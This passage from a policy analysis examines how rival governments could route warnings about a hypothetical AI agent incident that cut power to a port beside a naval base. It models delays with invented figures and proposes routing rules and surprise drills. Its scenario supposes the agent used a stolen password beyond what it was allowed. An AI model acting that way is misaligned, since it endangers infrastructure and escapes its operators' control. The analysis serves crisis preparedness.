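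With a dedicated channel, country B may get two different accounts. At 03:00 country A's AI office tells its counterpart in country B that a civilian agent malfunctioned and that the company has stopped it. Ten minutes later country A's CERT, replying to a question about the address, writes that an intruder used a stolen password and that it is investigating a break-in. Both offices are being honest, because the agent did use the password. But country B's officials call a meeting to decide which account to believe, and at 04:00 the admiral hears only that country A has changed its story.

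Suppose instead that the two governments have added an AI protocol to their defence link. At 03:00 country A's defence ministry sends the agreed form to a naval officer who knows that his base has lost mains power and that country A's warships are offshore. From the form he learns that country A's military knows about the power cut. He now suspects that the accident was preparation for an attack and that the message is an attempt to gain time. The admiral sends his ships out of harbour without waiting until 04:00. Country A's captains see them on radar and have to guess why they left, since nobody has told the captains about the port.

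A shared front desk does best in this example, but only because an officer checks that each recipient has replied. Country A's front desk sends the form at 02:10, and country B's acknowledges it at 02:25 and forwards it to the CERT and naval headquarters. The navy's copy goes to an inbox that nobody reads at night. At 03:00 the front desk officer notices that the navy has not replied and telephones. The admiral gets the message an hour before his decision, along with the CERT's confirmation that the password named in the form is the one the intruder used. If the officer had been busy with a second incident, the message might have stayed in the inbox until morning.

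The published proposals would probably treat this as a civilian incident. Karson and Koh include "unintended cross-border effects" in their channel's scope, so the port would qualify. But their channel does not cover the admiral's main question, which is who did this and why. The defence links in Godek and Elmgren's plan would not carry the message either, because the AI is civilian and only the effect is military. Under both plans, somebody would have to tell the navy separately.

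Country A at least knows the agent belongs to one of its own companies. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), a team with roots in California reported in October 2026 that it had found agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said the activity came from evaluations of third-party models. A government asking about agents like these might need answers from two companies, perhaps in two countries.

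### A simple model of the delay

A rough formula helps to show which part of the delay matters most:

Expected delay = sorting time + time to reach a desk + (chance it is the wrong desk × time to hand on)

The expected delay is the average time, over many incidents, from when the sending government learns of an incident to when the right office abroad has the message. All figures below are invented and in minutes.

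Suppose that links are split by domain, and that an officer takes 30 minutes to choose one and 60 to reach somebody on it. Suppose also that four messages in ten go to the wrong desk, which takes another 120 minutes to forward each one. The expected delay is then 30 + 60 + 0.4 × 120 = 138 minutes.

On a dedicated AI line without routing rules, sorting might take 45 minutes because the officer first has to decide whether the event counts as an AI incident. Reaching the staff at the other end takes only 15 minutes because they are waiting for such messages. With the same 0.4 chance of misrouting, the expected delay is 45 + 15 + 0.4 × 120 = 108 minutes. The AI line is half an hour faster, but it loses this advantage if its chance of misrouting rises above 0.65.

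A shared front desk requires little sorting by the sender, say 10 minutes, and takes 15 minutes to reach. But it never handles the incident itself, so it always counts as the wrong desk in the formula, which adds 120 minutes. The total delay is 10 + 15 + 120 = 145 minutes, the longest of the three. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Split by domain | Dedicated AI line | Shared front desk |
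|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 138 | 108 | 145 |
| Handing on takes 20 minutes | 98 | 68 | 45 |
| Handing on takes 240 minutes | 186 | 156 | 265 |
| The AI line misroutes 65% of messages | 138 | 138 | 145 |
| The domain links misroute only 15% | 108 | 108 | 145 |
| The AI line takes 45 minutes to reach | 138 | 138 | 145 |
| The AI line takes 90 minutes to reach | 138 | 183 | 145 |

Whether a front desk is worth having depends on how quickly offices can hand a message on. It is the fastest of the three options if they take less than about 58 minutes, and the slowest if they take more than about 108. Handover time doesn't change the speed gap between the AI line and the domain links as long as they misroute equally often. The AI line's advantage over the domain links depends on having someone to answer at night and on not misrouting many more messages than they do.

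An added protocol uses desks that already exist, so it mainly saves sorting time. Even if a clear form eliminated sorting time, the delay would be 108 minutes, the same as for the AI line. The protocol would be faster than the AI line only if the form also reduced misrouting.

The starting figures understate how hard the port incident is, because different parts of it belong to different desks. An AI office is the right place to ask whether the agent has stopped, but the admiral always needs a different desk, so his expected delay over the AI line is 45 + 15 + 120 = 180 minutes, an hour more than he has.

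An average can also mislead. With the starting figures, a message over the domain links takes 90 minutes if it goes to the right desk and 210 if it doesn't. Over the AI line it takes 60 or 180. The admiral will wait 120 minutes from the moment country A knows, so on both lines the message arrives in time only if it goes to the right desk, and the AI line's half-hour lead makes no difference to him.

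In the model, the first wrong desk always hands the message to the right one. If each handover has the same 40% risk of reaching another wrong desk, the delays rise to 170 minutes for the domain links and 140 for the AI line. The AI line then stops being faster at a misrouting rate of 48% instead of 65%.

An officer who spends longer sorting a message should be less likely to misroute it. When a handover takes two hours, ten more minutes of sorting are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of misrouting by more than about eight percentage points. When a handover takes 20 minutes, the reduction would have to be more than 50 points, so she should send the message at once and let the other side correct her.

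The model's largest omission is the time before a government learns of the incident. For US operators of critical infrastructure, the 72-hour reporting limit alone is 4,320 minutes, and its final regulations had not taken effect when ExecutiveGov described it. The model also counts a message as delivered once the right office has it, but in the defence-link example that office received the message within an hour and did not believe it.

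### Routing rules and what they cost

Handovers get faster and contradictions fewer mainly through rules, and two existing arrangements include rules of this kind. One is the IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017), under which 18 organisations divide the work in a radiation emergency. They coordinate through a committee set up in September 1986, after Chernobyl, according to the IAEA's *Inter-Agency Response to Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies*.

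The other is the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), or Directive 41, which assigns lead roles within the US government for a major cyber incident. PYMNTS, citing Nextgov/FCW, reported that the Trump administration later planned to review and possibly revise it, so the roles described here are the 2016 ones.

#### Any desk must accept the message

Under the radiation plan, any participating organisation that receives credible news of an emergency must inform the IAEA and the other participants. Directive 41 gives a similar duty to whichever US agency first learns of a cyber incident. Under such a rule, country A's defence officer could not simply have sent the report back to the cyber agency.

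One drawback is that every desk has to be trained on the form and the telephone numbers, including desks that may never use them. Another is that more people would see details of an unrepaired flaw in the port's controls, making them harder to keep secret.

#### One incident number on every link

If country A's AI office and its CERT had used the same case number, country B would have seen at once that "malfunction" and "break-in" described one event. The two governments need a rule for who issues the number, because country B's CERT opened its own case at 01:20, before country A knew about the incident. The simplest rule is that both governments keep the earlier number and show any later one beside it until everyone has switched to the earlier one.

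A shared number can also wrongly link separate incidents. If thieves had used the confusion to break into the port's customs office, engineers might have blamed the agent for the break-in too. Somebody therefore has to be able to split a case. Directive 41 gives investigators the job of linking related incidents, which is sensible because they see the evidence. Military staff may object that a shared number reveals to civilians that a secret message about the same event exists.

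#### One lead office, with copies to the others

In a radiation emergency, the IAEA is the focal point. It receives reports, checks unconfirmed ones and shares what it learns. The World Health Organization still leads on public health, and the International Maritime Organization still alerts ships at sea or in port.

The plan applies whether the cause is an accident, negligence or a crime. If the organisations suspect a crime, they can bring in the police bodies INTERPOL and Europol without choosing a new focal point. An AI agreement needs this feature because officials at the port could not have known at 01:20 whether they were dealing with an accident or an attack. But the radiation plan's entries on how Europol and INTERPOL would help to assess an emergency with a suspected criminal cause read "Not yet defined".

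Under Directive 41, three agencies lead parts of the response at the same time. The Justice Department, through the FBI, investigates who is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security helps the victim protect and repair its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. In a major incident, a temporary group brings them together.

If the port were American, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) would bring in the departments responsible for transport and energy, and put the Pentagon in charge of any incident on its own network. But the naval base has lost its electricity and its network may still be working, so the Pentagon rule may not apply. The annex requires a combined group when an incident has both cyber and physical effects, but someone would still have to include the Navy.

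Neither text specifies which of these offices should answer country A. The annex lists international outreach among the tasks the group coordinates but does not assign it to an agency. MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* reported that Lisa Monaco, then President Obama's homeland security adviser, said the directive would help companies and citizens who ask "who do I call for help?" The directive does not answer that question for a foreign government, which might get separate replies from the FBI, Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

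The roles may also have shifted since 2016. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, was left out of the White House's latest AI project. As a result, the officials who would help the port's engineers might have little contact with those who deal with the freight company.

A single lead office would prevent the three replies, but it can become a bottleneck, and it may interpret every incident through its own specialty. If the CERT leads, the admiral may receive a careful account of a password flaw but no information about the warships. Sending copies to the other offices reduces that risk, as long as they can add corrections without the lead's permission.

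The lead should not expect to command anyone. The radiation plan leaves each organisation's mandate unchanged, and Directive 41 does not change the agencies' powers. An AI lead office could ask the navy to wait for more facts, but only the navy's superiors could order it to wait.

Under the radiation plan, the organisations also try to agree on what they tell the public, and if they can't, each speaks only about its own area of competence. Country A's offices could apply this rule to their messages abroad. Under it, the CERT would have reported the stolen password and left the AI office to explain the cause, and the two accounts would have been consistent.

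#### An acknowledged handover

An office should remain responsible for a message until another office confirms that it has taken over. After a serious nuclear accident, the IAEA emails nearby states (those within 1,000 kilometres, for a power station) and asks them to confirm receipt. It then telephones those that have not confirmed. The European Commission runs its own alert system and contacts any member that has not responded within an hour.

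Confirming receipt is not enough for an AI incident, because the naval officer on the defence link could have done that and still believed he was reading a trick. A better reply has two parts, "we have it" within minutes and "we are dealing with it, and this is our contact" later. Some offices will hesitate to send the second part because it commits them to act. The front desk then needs a senior official who can assign the case at night, and a small country might struggle to keep one available.

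#### Fixed triggers for calling leaders

Officials should not have to debate in the middle of the night whether an incident is serious enough to wake a president. The clearest trigger is the one Melanie Sisson gave VOA, an effect on nuclear command. A fuller list could include these four:

- any effect on nuclear weapons, their command or their warning systems
- a loss of power, communications or control at a base or on a warship that nobody can explain after 30 minutes
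- a decision by either side to raise its forces' alert because of the incident
- two official accounts that still conflict after an hour

Both real arrangements specify which facts lead to which steps. The radiation plan sorts nuclear emergencies into classes and lists what each organisation is expected to do in each class. Under Directive 41, the coordinating group must form if a major incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic, and any two of the agencies that regularly take part can also request that it form.

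At the port, the rule about unexplained losses would have applied at 01:30, half an hour before country A's government knew about the agent. Country B would have called, and country A's only honest answer would have been that it would ask its companies. Country A could also have ordered its warships to move further away, which might have reassured the admiral more than any explanation.

Fixed triggers will sometimes alert leaders to a minor fault, such as a broken switch. They could also expose a weakness, because a government that calls about its nuclear command tells a rival that something has gone wrong there. To limit this, the caller could say that a trigger applies without saying which. If the list has several triggers, the rival would still wonder whether nuclear command was affected, but it could not tell from the call alone.

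These two arrangements are weaker evidence of what would work between rivals than between friends. The organisations in the radiation plan do not have to ask whether another member is about to attack them, and American agencies share a president who can settle their disputes. The rules of both arrangements show how to move a message between offices, but they are less useful for persuading a military commander to believe it.

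### A drill without warning

Using a plan can reveal gaps that careful planning missed. The IAEA introduced the radiation plan in 2000, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the organisations found that they needed a separate working group on air and sea transport. They now hold a large exercise every few years. It lasts at least 24 hours, and the IAEA starts looking for a host country at least 18 months ahead. They also hold a shorter exercise every two years, on a set date, to test their joint procedures and especially their public statements.

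Long preparation suits an exercise with many countries, but it also gives every office time to look up the rules. To find bad routing, the two governments need a short, unannounced drill that requires duty staff to act on the message, which the UN's contact checks don't do.

A few controllers on each side would agree on a period of about three months and tell nobody else the date. One weekend night, country A's controllers would send a notice to a desk in country B chosen at random. The notice would say that software operating from country A may have interrupted the power at a port about an hour ago, that a naval facility may be affected, and that the cause is unknown. It would not contain the words "AI", "cyber" or "military", so the person who opens it would have to decide which desk should handle it.

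The controllers would record when the desk acknowledged the notice and when the CERT, naval headquarters and the AI office each received it. Forty minutes later they would send a second message mentioning a stolen password, over a different link but with the same incident number. If country B's staff open a new case, the numbering has failed. The controllers should also take one regular contact off duty for the night without telling his colleagues, because a real incident might happen while he is asleep.

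Then they would compare the replies. Every office that answers should agree on whether the activity has stopped and whom to call next. It counts as agreement if two offices both say they don't know the cause, but not if one says "malfunction" and the other says "attack." A reply of "this is not for us" is a failure even if it arrives in two minutes.

Every message must carry the word "exercise" in both languages, and the naval commanders on both sides need to know that a drill may happen during those months. This makes the drill less realistic, but a fake notice about a naval base could otherwise cause the alarm the drill is meant to prevent. The controllers should keep a voice line open so they can stop the drill at once, and they should postpone it if either side's forces are on alert. Each government should first try the drill among its own ministries, where a mistake would cause only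 embarrassment.

The drills would also replace some of the invented figures in the model. They would measure handover times fairly quickly, but the misrouting rate would take much longer to estimate. If four notices out of ten went to the wrong desk, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so ten drills would not be enough to tell whether it was above 65%. They would show which desks had misrouted the notice, though, and the staff there could correct their instructions the following week. The directive's annex requires a report within 30 days after a real incident, and the same deadline would suit a drill.
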